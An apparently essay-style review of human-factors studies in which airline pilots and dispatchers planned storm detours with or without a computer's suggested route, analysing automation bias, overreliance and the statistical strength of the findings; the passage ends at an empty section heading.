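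Pilots who let the computer find the route never had to choose a leg out of DPR. According to Layton and colleagues, 18 of these 20 pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded that it was fine, without focusing on the choice at DPR. One asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, noted that the flight would be shorter with plenty of fuel left, and selected the route. Nothing he said suggested that he had thought about the storm moving.

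In the longer report, Smith and colleagues place the effect at two points in planning, generating options and evaluating them. This fits the mechanism well, since the pilots who sketched routes evaluated them most closely while generating them, as a by-product of having to click on the next waypoint.

This explanation is more useful to a designer than the label "overreliance" because it suggests a remedy, which is to give pilots a reason to look closely at the choice at DPR.

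Some of the difference in margins, however, would probably have appeared even if all thirty pilots had been equally worried about the forecast. The computer looked for the shortest route that avoided the forecast weather. Such a route tends to pass close to the edge of a storm, so anyone who accepted it got a narrow margin, whatever he had been thinking. A person drawing by hand is unlikely to find exactly the shortest route.

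The evidence for the zooming step is also weaker than the rest. Layton and colleagues do not report how many pilots in each group zoomed in near DPR or voiced doubts about the forecast. They say that pilots who used the computer's route often did not display the jet routes, but their counts show that 14 of the 20 displayed them at some point in Case 1. Those 14 pilots may have glanced at the jet routes without studying the choice at DPR. Counts of zooming and of remarks about the forecast would have been better evidence.

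The researchers worked out the explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted in general that an automatic suggestion would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not expected the sketching pilots to choose a wider northern route. They admit that they made the same mistake as the pilots with the automatic version, by failing to think through what an uncertain forecast would mean for this particular storm. They conclude that general predictions are not enough, and that designers need to work through specific situations in detail and then test the design with users.

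### Case 2: more exploration and a worse route

Case 2 complicates the impression Case 1 could give that drawing routes by hand is simply the more thoughtful way to plan. The aircraft was eight minutes out of Oakland, flying to Joliet, Illinois, and a solid line of thunderstorms lay across its path. Detours to the north and south both looked plausible and were almost equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one headwinds.

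The southern part of the storm looked smaller on the radar, and the researchers expected this to draw pilots using the sketching version south. Four of those ten pilots went south, compared with one using the constraints version and none using the automatic version. Their southern routes burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern ones. The researchers report a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.044). An exact calculation on the same counts gives about 0.09, so the result is suggestive, though it is more convincing because they had predicted it.

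Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map. One of the pilots who went south looked at the fronts and the radar, drew a southern route, checked it for turbulence, compared it with the original plan and accepted it. He drew no other route and did not check the winds. Layton and colleagues blame such choices partly on how many routes were possible and partly on how much data there was, because a pilot who is busy drawing may never look at the chart that matters.

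But failing to look north cannot explain all four choices. Eight of the ten sketching pilots drew routes in both directions, so at least two of the four who chose south did too. The program accounted for wind in its fuel and time calculations and displayed the totals for every route at the bottom of the right screen, so these pilots chose south even though figures favouring north were available. The published counts don't show why. The pilots may, for example, have overlooked the totals, drawn a poor northern route, or decided that getting past what looked like the smaller storm was worth 3% of the fuel.

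The other two groups explored far more than they had in Case 1. Half of the pilots with the constraints version and four of those with the automatic version worked out both directions. The sketching pilots still did so most often, but the difference was not significant. Smith and colleagues conclude that making people draw their own routes does not guarantee they will explore more alternatives or look at all the relevant data, and that a suggestion from the computer does not stop people from exploring on their own.

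Only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group opened the wind map, fewer than in either of the other groups, yet nine of the ten took the efficient route. The computer's route protected them from the consequences of not checking. One of these pilots thought he could go either north or south and let the computer decide. He then checked its northern route for turbulence and distance from the thunderstorms, and said he would keep an eye on the storms.

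It is less clear how much the sound suggestion was due to the computer's method rather than luck. Both the 1994 article and the longer report describe the route finder as looking for the shortest route. If so, it ignored the wind when it chose a direction, and the pilots were partly lucky that the shortest route also had the tailwind. The two detours were nearly the same length, so it could easily have suggested the southern one. The 1991 progress report instead describes the tool as finding the path that uses the least fuel, in which case the tailwind would have been a good reason for it to choose north.

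### Case 4: when pilots disagree about the best route

In Case 4, the aircraft was 19 minutes out of Albuquerque on its way to New Orleans, and a single thunderstorm near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. The shortest way around the storm was to the north, but that went against pilots' common rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm. Going south would burn 368 more pounds of fuel, about 2%, and take three minutes longer. A pilot could also keep to the original route and fly over the storm, accepting some turbulence and the risk that the storm would grow.

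Here the version made little difference to which route pilots chose. In both the sketching and constraints groups, five pilots went north, four went south and one flew over the storm. In the automatic group, seven went north, two went south and one flew over the storm. The automatic group was slightly more likely to follow the computer's suggestion, but with ten pilots per group the difference could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues think the version may have mattered less because there were far fewer sensible routes to find.

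The pilots disagreed mostly about how to weigh fuel against safety. Isolated storms in Texas can grow quickly and unpredictably, and a third of the pilots thought that staying on the southern side was worth the extra fuel. The computer had no information about which pilots held this view. The researchers take this as a strong reason to let people create their own alternatives even when the computer offers a route, since nobody can say objectively which pilots were right.

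Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one class of solutions, compared with six sketching pilots and five with the constraints version. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its direction is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted and had found in Case 1.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers counted. The pilot described in Case 1 who accepted the automatic suggestion worked out no other alternative in detail, yet they counted all ten pilots in his group as having explored one class, so they must have included the computer's route. On this rule, a pilot with the automatic version needed to draw only a southern route to reach two classes, while a sketching pilot had to draw both a northern and a southern one. This made it easier for the automatic group to look thorough, which makes its low count in Case 1 more striking and its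 high count in Case 4 less so.

Still, the computer's suggestion may have encouraged pilots to compare routes. A pilot who thinks it best to pass upwind of storms has a reason to try another route when the computer suggests a downwind one, and has time to do it because one route is already on the screen. One pilot with the automatic version checked the computer's northern route for turbulence, drew a southern one, compared the totals, looked at more weather data and chose the southern route.

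One pilot with the constraints version asked for a route without turbulence or precipitation and got a northern one, then drew a southern route to compare. At first he said it didn't matter which he chose. Then he noticed that he might be able to fly over the weather, so he relaxed his limits and ran the route finder again, but still got a northern route. He considered how uncertain the forecast was, where the aircraft would be in relation to the storm, and what he would have to give up to avoid the risk completely. He chose the southern route to be sure of missing the storm. He had used the computer's search to test his own thinking, and this led him to raise the same doubts about the forecast that drawing had prompted in Case 1.

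### The displays they opened

Pilots mostly did not open fewer displays when the computer made suggestions, as one might expect them to if suggestions made them less careful. The table below gives the number of pilots who opened each kind of display, in the order sketching, constraints, automatic.

| | Fronts | Radar | Winds | Jet routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 9, 8, 9 | 9, 10, 9 | 7, 5, 6 | 10, 9, 5 |
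| Case 2 | 7, 7, 8 | 10, 10, 9 | 7, 3, 7 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Case 4 | 8, 7, 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 4, 4 | 10, 8, 9 |

The only clear difference Layton and colleagues found in these cases was that half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes in Case 1. They take this as evidence that many of those pilots evaluated the route in general terms, without looking at the particular legs. The comparison with the sketching group is not quite fair, because the sketching pilots had to display the jet routes to click on the waypoints. The constraints group is a better comparison, since its pilots could also get a finished route without opening that display, and nine of them opened it. Pilots who asked for a route may therefore have been a little more interested in its details than pilots who were simply shown one.

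The similar counts do not contradict the explanation of Case 1, where the important difference was what the pilots were trying to do when they looked at the weather map. A pilot may have the radar on the screen either to check that a finished route stays clear of the storm or to choose the next leg.

The analysis covers the alternatives that pilots explored and the information they viewed, but not how long they took to decide. Some sketching pilots had trouble finding a good route, and the researchers suggest that this could use up time in an urgent situation. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

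### Weighing the computer's search

The clearest benefit of the computer's search was efficiency. The computer's plan avoided the headwinds in Case 2, whether by design or by luck, and left the original route at a good place in Case 1. Two of the sketching pilots in Case 1 turned off at the second possible waypoint instead of the first, which used more fuel. A program can check every waypoint and catch details like this, which a person easily misses when there are many to choose from.

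The drawback appeared mainly in how pilots evaluated the route. In Case 1, pilots who received a finished route seemed to give less thought to the chance that the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the computer's suggestions helped pilots find efficient plans but reduced their role in evaluating them. The trade-off isn't fixed, since in Cases 2 and 4 many pilots who received a suggestion still worked out the other direction, and some rejected the suggestion for good reasons.

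All three versions included the same evaluation tools, and no group worked with paper charts, so the experiment cannot show how the tools affected deliberation. The pilots' comments suggest the effect was large. One said that on a Boeing 767 he could enter a new destination and see the fuel and time, but working out a whole new route with a map "takes forever". A pilot who can try a route in a minute or two may well try several, even if he has to draw each one himself.

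Other pilots liked having some of the work done for them. One praised the testbed, saying "it's like delegating responsibility".

In these three cases, the delegation did no visible harm. Layton and colleagues judged every plan the thirty pilots chose to be acceptable, though some used more fuel and time than others. Judging by outcomes alone, a designer would have good reason to include the computer's search. The sketching pilots' wider margin in Case 1 would have been worth the extra distance only if the storm had moved further than forecast. Each case ended when the pilot made his decision, so the experiment did not show whether the margin was needed.

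## The flight-planning experiment where the computer's suggestion was poor

In Case 3 the computer's route ran so close to severe storms that a small error in the forecast could have made it dangerous. Layton and colleagues picked this case to find out whether pilots who saw the suggestion from the start would still use what they knew about forecasts to reject it.

### Scattered storms between Cheyenne and San Antonio

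The aircraft was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on its way to San Antonio. Thunderstorm cells were scattered over a large area, whereas in the other three cases the pilot had to get around a single storm or a line of storms. The cells' tops were between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the 43,000-foot cells was directly on the planned route. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The forecast showed the cells moving north and slightly east and, according to the longer report by Smith and colleagues, merging. The storm pattern came from real data provided by the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

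The pilot could take an eastern or a western route. The eastern route passed between two large, severe storm cells in Texas, and very close to where the forecast showed an intense cell. Storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the two cells could have joined while the aircraft was on its way. The western route avoided that gap, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight.

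The computer suggested the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain, and the turbulence and precipitation forecast for the gap between the cells were within the computer's limits.

With the limits at their default of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed the eastern route, but if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed the western one. A pilot who asked for the smoothest flight therefore got the worse route, because the limits applied only to the weather forecast for the route itself, not to the distance from storms on either side.

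In their 1997 article, Smith and colleagues use "brittleness" for more than situations that the designers failed to foresee, which is what the word usually suggests. They also use it when designers knowingly choose an oversimplified model of the task because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. Case 3 fits the second sense better, because the researchers knew that their program ignored uncertainty in the forecast and looked for a case where this would matter.

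### What the thirty pilots did

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten for each version of the testbed.

| Case 3 | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Explored more than one class of solutions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Opened the fronts display | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Opened the radar display | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Opened the winds display | 5 | 1 | 5 |
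| Opened the jet routes display | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The automatic group explored the most and also accepted the poor route most often. Nine of its ten members explored more than one class of route and four chose the computer's eastern route, so at least three of those four must have explored another class before choosing it.

Lack of information doesn't explain the result either. All thirty pilots looked at the radar. The constraints group opened the fewest displays and explored the fewest classes, but seven of its ten pilots still avoided the eastern route.

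### Comparing two routes and taking the worse one

Layton and colleagues describe in detail one of the four automatic pilots, who had said in Case 1 that he couldn't see any better way to plan the flight. This time he compared the suggested route with the original one on time, fuel and turbulence before looking at any weather. Then he compared the two routes against the weather and drew his own western route through Amarillo and Roswell. He found the moderate turbulence in the last third of that flight, rejected the route, and took the computer's eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would actually prefer the western route.

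Several other pilots with the automatic version did much the same. Some drew the western route by hand, and others got it by relaxing the limits and running the search again. They opened the turbulence display, ruled out the western route, saw no other plausible alternative and went back to the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather was around the eastern route.

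The researchers connect this with elimination by aspects, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person picks one feature, drops every option that fails on it, and repeats this with other features until only one option is left. Someone looking for a flat might drop everything above a certain rent and then everything without a lift. This saves effort because the person never weighs a good feature against a bad one. But it can also eliminate the best option for a single flaw and keep another with a worse flaw that the person never checked.

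Turbulence was an especially poor basis for comparing the routes because the computer had built the eastern route to have no forecast turbulence. The western route was therefore bound to look worse on the turbulence display, whatever else was wrong with the eastern one. The danger on the eastern route came from storms that might move away from their forecast positions.

The turbulence was also a weak reason to reject the western route, since it was forecast only up to 29,000 feet and the aircraft could fly at 33,000. One pilot with the constraints version asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, so he got the same eastern suggestion as the automatic group. He checked it, looked further at the weather, and drew a western route, then raised the altitude of one leg to avoid the turbulence. Next he tried to find out what was causing the turbulence. He went back to the eastern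 route, tried a variation on the western one, and spent a long time studying how the weather was developing. He finally chose his first western route, knowing he might have to change it later.

Both pilots put an eastern and a western route on the screen, so they score the same on a count of route classes. But when they found a flaw in a route, the pilot in the constraints condition tried to repair it, while the pilot in the automatic condition dropped it.

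By the definition used so far, the pilot in the automatic condition relied too much on the computer, because he accepted a route that his own knowledge should have led him to reject. But he didn't accept it blindly, since he had produced the better route himself and then rejected it. Layton and colleagues therefore attribute the error to two faults in how these pilots compared routes: they rejected a plan on a single criterion, and they accepted the computer's suggestion by default once they had ruled out the alternative.

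The debriefing partly supports the researchers. According to the December 1991 progress report by Smith and colleagues, all four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route concluded afterwards that it was a very poor choice. They knew enough to see this when the researchers asked them to judge the full range of routes. However, pilots who have to go back over a decision may well guess that something was wrong with it. The researchers also don't report what the real storms did next, so the case against the eastern route rests on expert judgment, including the pilots' later judgments of their own choices.

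### Poor plans without a suggestion

One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route without the computer's help. He spent a fair amount of time on the weather. Then he zoomed in on the area around Denver, with the map showing the forecast for an hour later, and saw moderate storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado.

From Pueblo he could go to Tucumcari, New Mexico, or Amarillo, Texas. He chose Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. From there he could go to Wichita Falls, Abilene or back towards Tucumcari, and he chose Wichita Falls. That leg took him between the two severe cells. Each step made sense when he took it, but he never compared going east with going west. He too said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly better.

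Layton and colleagues also call this elimination by aspects, treating each choice of the next waypoint as an aspect. In Case 1, choosing one leg at a time had led sketching pilots to doubt the forecast. Here, it gave the pilot a close view of each leg without showing the whole route.

He also made the simpler mistake of relying on the forecast map when he needed the current one. The storms south of Pueblo appeared only on the forecast map, and an airliner that has just left Cheyenne reaches Pueblo in well under an hour. Some other pilots made the same mistake and seemed not to notice which map they were looking at. The researchers call this disorientation.

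The other nine sketching pilots avoided the eastern route, but not all of them planned well. One flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. He counts as a success if pilots are judged only on whether they avoided the computer's route. Two others each tried six times to draw a route, abandoning some attempts partway.

A fourth sketching pilot probably deliberated more thoroughly than any other pilot the article describes. He would have preferred to wait for the weather to clear, but the aircraft was already in the air. He ruled out flying over the storms because of their height. After trying several western routes, he chose one much farther west than the computer's western route. This cautious route was fairly expensive in fuel, but he noted that Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas were all available if he had to land elsewhere. He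 kept drawing even after deciding to start out on that route, in case he found something better.

By contrast, one pilot with the constraints version did well with very little work. He first considered keeping to the original route and flying between the storms. He looked briefly at the weather and asked the computer for a route with light turbulence and light precipitation, the limits he had used in Cases 1 and 2. Those limits happened to produce the western route. He saw that it added little time and that the original route went through the thunderstorms, and he accepted the computer's route. If he had set stricter limits, the same few minutes of work might have led him to accept the eastern route.

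Some of the constraints group's results may therefore depend on which limits the pilots entered. The researchers don't report how many pilots chose each setting, or how the three who took the eastern route chose it. They attribute the poor choices in all three groups to rejecting routes on a single criterion, but give examples only from the sketching and automatic groups.

### How much four against one can show

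Smith and colleagues begin the longer report by stating that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The figure comes from four pilots in one group of ten and one pilot in another. The researchers tested the differences in final routes for statistical significance in Cases 1 and 2 but report no such test for Case 3.

Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a two-sided p of about 0.30 (this is a new calculation, not the researchers' own). If the version made no difference and five of these twenty pilots were going to take the eastern route regardless, random assignment would still split them at least as unevenly as four and one about 30% of the time. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, which arguably justifies a one-sided test, but that still gives a p of about 0.15. Combining the constraints and automatic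 groups, because both could get a finished route from the computer, gives seven of twenty against one of ten, with a two-sided p of about 0.21.

Ten pilots per group are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so these results don't rule out an effect of the suggestion. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and one out of ten with a rate up to about 45%. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, the experiment would have needed more than thirty pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

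With groups this small, one pilot's habits can also affect the result a great deal. The sketching pilot who reached the eastern route by himself had gone south in Case 2 after drawing a single route and never checking the winds. He may have tended to stop at his first workable route. If he had happened to be in the automatic group and had again chosen the eastern route, and his replacement among the sketchers had avoided it, the result could have been five against none. With a second pilot like him among the sketchers, it could have been four against two.

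The researchers' reports are also inconsistent about Case 3. In the interim results from the 1991 progress report, four of ten pilots in the automatic group made the poor choice, as did one of seven in the sketching group and none of nine in the constraints group. Only one constraints pilot was missing from that count, so the group's final figure could have been at most one, but the published figure is three.

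The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted different things. The interim figure covers pilots who took a route they later called very poor, while the 1994 figure covers everyone who took the eastern route. Two or three pilots in the constraints group may have taken that route without later calling it very poor. Alternatively, the researchers may have reclassified some of the routes. Neither publication explains the change, which affects the interpretation quite a lot. In the interim figures, pilots who asked for a route did far better than pilots who were given one without asking, but in the final figures the two groups hardly differ.

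### Did the suggestion count as exploration?

The exploration counts have a firmer statistical basis. For the split of five, three and nine, Layton and colleagues report significance at the 0.022 level, and an exact test gives about 0.035. But that test compares all three groups, and much of the difference comes from how little the constraints group explored. Comparing only the automatic and sketching groups, nine against five, gives a p-value of about 0.14.

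The counting rule probably favoured the automatic group here, as it did in Case 4. If the computer's suggestion counted as one class, a pilot in that group reached two classes as soon as he produced a western route.

Without counting the computer's suggestion, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group produced at least one class of solutions, compared with all ten in the sketching group. A proper comparison also requires the number of pilots in the automatic group who produced two classes without the suggestion, which the researchers don't give. A count of specific routes would help too, but they report no figures for it, even though they list it among their measures for Case 3. The claim that the automatic group explored more than the sketching group is therefore doubtful.

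Comparing the automatic group with itself avoids the problem, since the same rule applied to it in every case. None of its ten pilots went beyond the suggested class in Case 1, four did in Case 2, and nine did in Case 3. The pilots clearly responded to the harder weather in Case 3 by looking for other routes, and six of the ten rejected the suggestion, after nearly all of them had followed it in Cases 1 and 2. Relying on the pilot to catch the computer's error still failed for four of the ten, even though they were in a quiet room, had nothing else to do, and were thinking aloud in front of a camera.

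The counting rule doesn't affect the most important finding about deliberation, which is that at least three of the four pilots who accepted the poor route had put an alternative on the screen themselves. The problem arose after they had generated another option, so a designer cannot judge an aid only by how many alternatives people produce with it.

### The dispatchers and the 1997 article

The researchers also ran the experiment with airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993) describes a study of 27 dispatchers that was otherwise identical to the one with the pilots. In 1991 the team planned to recruit 30, ten for each version, and by that December it had data from 22.

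The dispatcher report examines when a computer's suggestions improve or worsen planning and how they change a dispatcher's thinking. It also covers the testbed's design, including its graphical maps and spreadsheet of flight data, and how well dispatchers recognize that a flight needs a new plan and find a good one. Dispatchers are a useful second group because they plan whole routes from scratch every working day. Pilots rarely do, which might partly explain why a pilot would accept a bad route. The same error among dispatchers would be harder to attribute to inexperience.

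The 1997 article combines the results for the 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots. Smith and colleagues conclude that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect a person's decision when it appears early in that person's own evaluation of a problem. They say it influences both how the person assesses the situation and how they evaluate alternatives. If the computer's brittleness leads to a poor recommendation, this influence can push the person strongly towards a poor decision.

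The mention of situation assessment adds to the 1994 account, which deals mostly with how pilots explored and evaluated routes. It fits the pilot in the automatic condition who compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He already had two routes in mind when he opened the weather maps, so he may have read them differently from someone still working out where the storms were and where they might go.

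It is harder to say how much the dispatchers strengthen the numerical result, because the article's abstract states the conclusion for both professions together, without counts for each version. The thirty pilots are also the same ones as before, so this isn't a third experiment. If the dispatchers divided evenly among the versions and chose the eastern route at the same rates as the pilots, the combined figures would be about eight of nineteen with the automatic version and two of nineteen with the sketching version, and Fisher's test would give a two-sided p of about 0.06. The result would be clearer if the dispatchers followed the suggestion more often than the pilots did, and weaker if they followed it less often. All 57 people also worked on the same four cases, only one of which had a poor suggestion, so the larger sample is better evidence of how people respond to this particular pattern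 of storms than of how they respond to poor suggestions in general.

The pilots' results also don't justify the word "early", because the automatic group's suggestion came unasked and with a spoken introduction as well as early. A constraints pilot could ask for a route almost as early, and at least one did so after only a brief look at the weather. In the published counts, three constraints pilots and four automatic pilots took the eastern route, which is little evidence that timing mattered. To test timing separately, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same poor route in the same words, some before they had looked at the weather and others after they had drawn their own route.

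## Why a ready-made suggestion shortens or redirects the search

When a computer suggests a plan, people may stop searching sooner because they already have a route that looks good enough, or they may keep looking but judge what they find differently. In the flight-planning experiment, the automatic group mostly stopped early in Case 1, but in Case 3 some pilots in that group drew other routes and still took the computer's poor one.

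A remedy for one effect may not work for the other. A quicker drawing tool should help people who stop early, but it would not have helped a pilot who had drawn the better route and rejected it. Researchers have proposed several causes, which overlap but lead to different predictions.

### Saving effort

Working out another plan takes time and attention, and someone who already has a decent plan has less to gain from doing so. If this is why people search less after seeing a suggestion, they should search more when the suggestion looks doubtful or when alternatives become easier to produce.

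A simple search model, using invented numbers, illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the time and trouble of considering each new alternative is equivalent to losing c in quality. Let V be the quality of the best plan so far. The next alternative beats V with probability 1 − V, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − V)/2. The expected gain from one more alternative is therefore (1 − V)²/2, and the search is worth continuing while this exceeds c.

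With c = 0.02, the gain equals the cost at V = 0.8, so the person stops at the first plan worth more than 0.8. One plan in five is that good, so the person examines five on average. The chosen plan is worth 0.9 on average, halfway between 0.8 and 1, and subtracting the average search cost of 0.1 leaves a net value of 0.8.

Now suppose a computer offers a plan that looks worth 0.85 and takes no effort to find. Considering one more alternative would add only about 0.011 on average, too little to justify the effort, so the search ends at once. If the plan really is worth 0.85, the person comes out 0.05 ahead, but only by saving effort, because an unaided search would have produced a slightly better plan, worth 0.9 on average. An airline that cares more about fuel and safety than about a few minutes of the pilot's work might prefer that the pilot had searched.

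Some suggestions are worse than they look. If a fraction p of them are worth only 0.4 and the person can't tell which, accepting them all gives an average of 0.85 − 0.45p. This is higher than the unaided 0.8 as long as fewer than about one suggestion in nine is poor. Someone who accepts every suggestion may therefore do better than someone who ignores them all, even though some are poor.

Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a similar result from a laboratory experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Some of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it, but did much worse on the events where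 the aid failed.

The evidence that people were saving effort is mixed. The ten pilots in the automatic condition explored more when the weather was harder, as the model would predict if they found the suggestion less convincing then. But Skitka's students with the aid reported trying just as hard and finding the task just as difficult as those without it, and they tracked the target no better. If they saved effort on monitoring, they didn't notice it or visibly use it elsewhere.

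How good a suggestion looks also depends on how the computer presents it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that some researchers partly blame how certain AI interfaces seem, since software often displays a diagnosis without a confidence level. In the model, this would make a plan worth 0.4 look like one worth 0.85. The same article notes that very experienced users can distrust AI too much. Such users would keep searching when they should stop.

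### A shorter search is not a biased comparison

Except for the disguised poor suggestions, the model assumes that people judge a plan's quality correctly. It can explain why someone stops searching early, but not why they would produce a better plan and then reject it.

The model also gives a pilot no reason to return to a plan he has passed over, because a suggestion good enough to accept in the end would have been good enough to accept at the start. Yet several pilots in Case 3 went back to the computer's route after drawing and rejecting a western one. Either they had drawn the western route to test the computer's, a step the model leaves out, or something had changed how good the routes looked to them.

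If the model allowed for errors in how people judge every plan, including their own, those errors would explain the bad choice, and the effort of searching would explain very little of it. The model also treats each alternative as an independent draw, but a pilot who has just seen a northern route may think of another northern route more easily than a southern one.

### The cost of checking advice

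A person can also check the suggestion without producing a rival plan. Suppose a check takes effort k and reveals the suggestion's value, and the person then searches if the suggestion is poor. Checking every suggestion gives an average of 0.85 − 0.05p − k, which is better than accepting them all unchecked if k is below 0.4p. When one suggestion in twenty is poor, a check is worthwhile only if k is below 0.02, the effort of producing one new alternative. People should therefore check less as checking takes more effort or the aid becomes more reliable.

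Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested the first of these predictions in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of them, an aid named the fault when something broke. These students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and valve flows, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

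Verifying a diagnosis took two readings for the simplest faults, three or four for harder ones, and two readings plus two test actions on the system for the hardest. On average, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the middle group and 91.1% for the hardest. The decline was small, but the researchers had told students to check every diagnosis, so it may be larger without that instruction. For the hardest faults, students whose aid would also carry out the repair skipped the most steps.

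The students also gradually stopped opening useful but inessential readings, while still opening nearly all the essential ones. This looks more like a sensible way to save effort than carelessness.

The effort of checking might also explain a biased comparison, if some faults in a plan are easier to check than others. The flight-planning testbed showed turbulence as one word for each leg, but a pilot had to work out for himself what would happen if a storm strayed from its forecast. A pilot who mostly checked turbulence would have favoured the eastern route in Case 3 because it had no forecast turbulence.

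This is a conjecture, since nobody varied how much effort these two checks took. An experimenter could test it by adding a one-click display of how close each route would come to the storms if the forecast were off by fifty miles. If the effort of checking was the problem, fewer pilots should then take the eastern route.

### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting point in response to later information. A pilot anchored on a suggested route might draw only small variations on it, or might draw a very different route but judge it by the criteria on which the suggestion does well. In either case, the suggestion should have more influence if the pilot sees it before forming his own view, and a first plan from a colleague should have much the same effect as one from a computer.

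The pilots in Case 3 are poor evidence for the first kind of anchoring, because the western routes they drew were far from the computer's eastern one. The second kind fits better. The pilot who compared the suggestion with the original route before looking at any weather may still have been judging routes by the terms of that comparison when he rejected his own western route for its turbulence. But pilots ordinarily worry about turbulence anyway, and the sketching pilots could check it too.

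Smith and colleagues reported in 1997 that early suggestions influenced pilots, which is consistent with anchoring, but their designs did not isolate the effect of timing. Every pilot also started with the dispatcher's original route on the map, so every group began with a plan. That route was a weak anchor, though, because it usually ran into the storms.

Layton and colleagues warn that people may fixate even on a set of several suggestions and miss a better plan that the computer overlooked. This is a caution about future designs, not a finding. One sketching pilot turned east in Case 3 and never reconsidered, which suggests that people can also fixate on their own plans.

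To separate anchoring from a special deference to computers, an experimenter could show everyone the same poor route but tell some people that it came from a computer, others that it came from a dispatcher, and others that it came from another pilot. If all three groups accepted it equally often, anchoring would be the better explanation.

### Complacency and automation bias

If complacency is the cause, we would expect people to skip checks, especially after a long run of good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's advice outweigh a proper analysis of the other information available. Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

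In her tracking experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The researchers had told the students with the aid that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not always right. Those students still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one.

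They might have acted without looking at the gauges, or looked and believed the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying an airliner with two engines. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

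Two other studies, one about a car and one about a nuclear power station, also found no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check, and that when they do check, they don't discount what they find.

The scenarios don't fully support that conclusion, because the students had both messages in front of them, with percentages for how far to trust each one. A pilot has to find the relevant reading, interpret it and judge its reliability himself, and he could make a mistake at any of these steps without preferring computers as such.

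People in the car and power-station studies also preferred action. When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to stop the car or shut down the reactor, people leaned towards whichever indicated that they should act. This preference disappeared when stopping the car meant stopping in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the tracking experiment, the aid generally prompted students to press something when the gauges gave no reason to, so some of their commission errors may have come from the same preference.

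The experiment by Manzey and colleagues is stronger evidence about checking, because the computer logged every reading the students opened. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary checks, which is consistent with complacency. The other 11 had opened every reading necessary to tell that the aid was wrong.

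Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of these students looked at the readings without taking them in. The team did not consider this conclusive, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation after the decision and asked the students what they had looked at and how the readings compared.

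They conclude from the two experiments that people may follow wrong advice because they don't check it fully, check it without paying attention, or notice the contradiction and discount it. Skitka had considered only the first and third reasons.

Experience with the aid also affects how much people check its advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which correct advice builds trust, people check less, nothing bad happens, and they check even less. In earlier experiments with much the same task, Bahner and colleagues found that people who had never seen the aid fail during training were less likely to verify its diagnoses. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues indicated that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes does.

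None of this applies directly to the pilots in Case 3. The students' readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who took them in should have rejected it. No display in the testbed contradicted the eastern route in that way. To see the danger, a pilot had to reason that the forecast might be wrong, and he could study the radar with full attention without doing so.

People may also regard the decision as partly the computer's. In the tracking experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questions after the task, so some may have been excusing mistakes they already knew about. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers of AI aids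 often automate a person's decision process without meaning to. The decision-maker then risks becoming a passive supervisor, which may reduce reflection and learning.

### Does "overreliance" explain anything?

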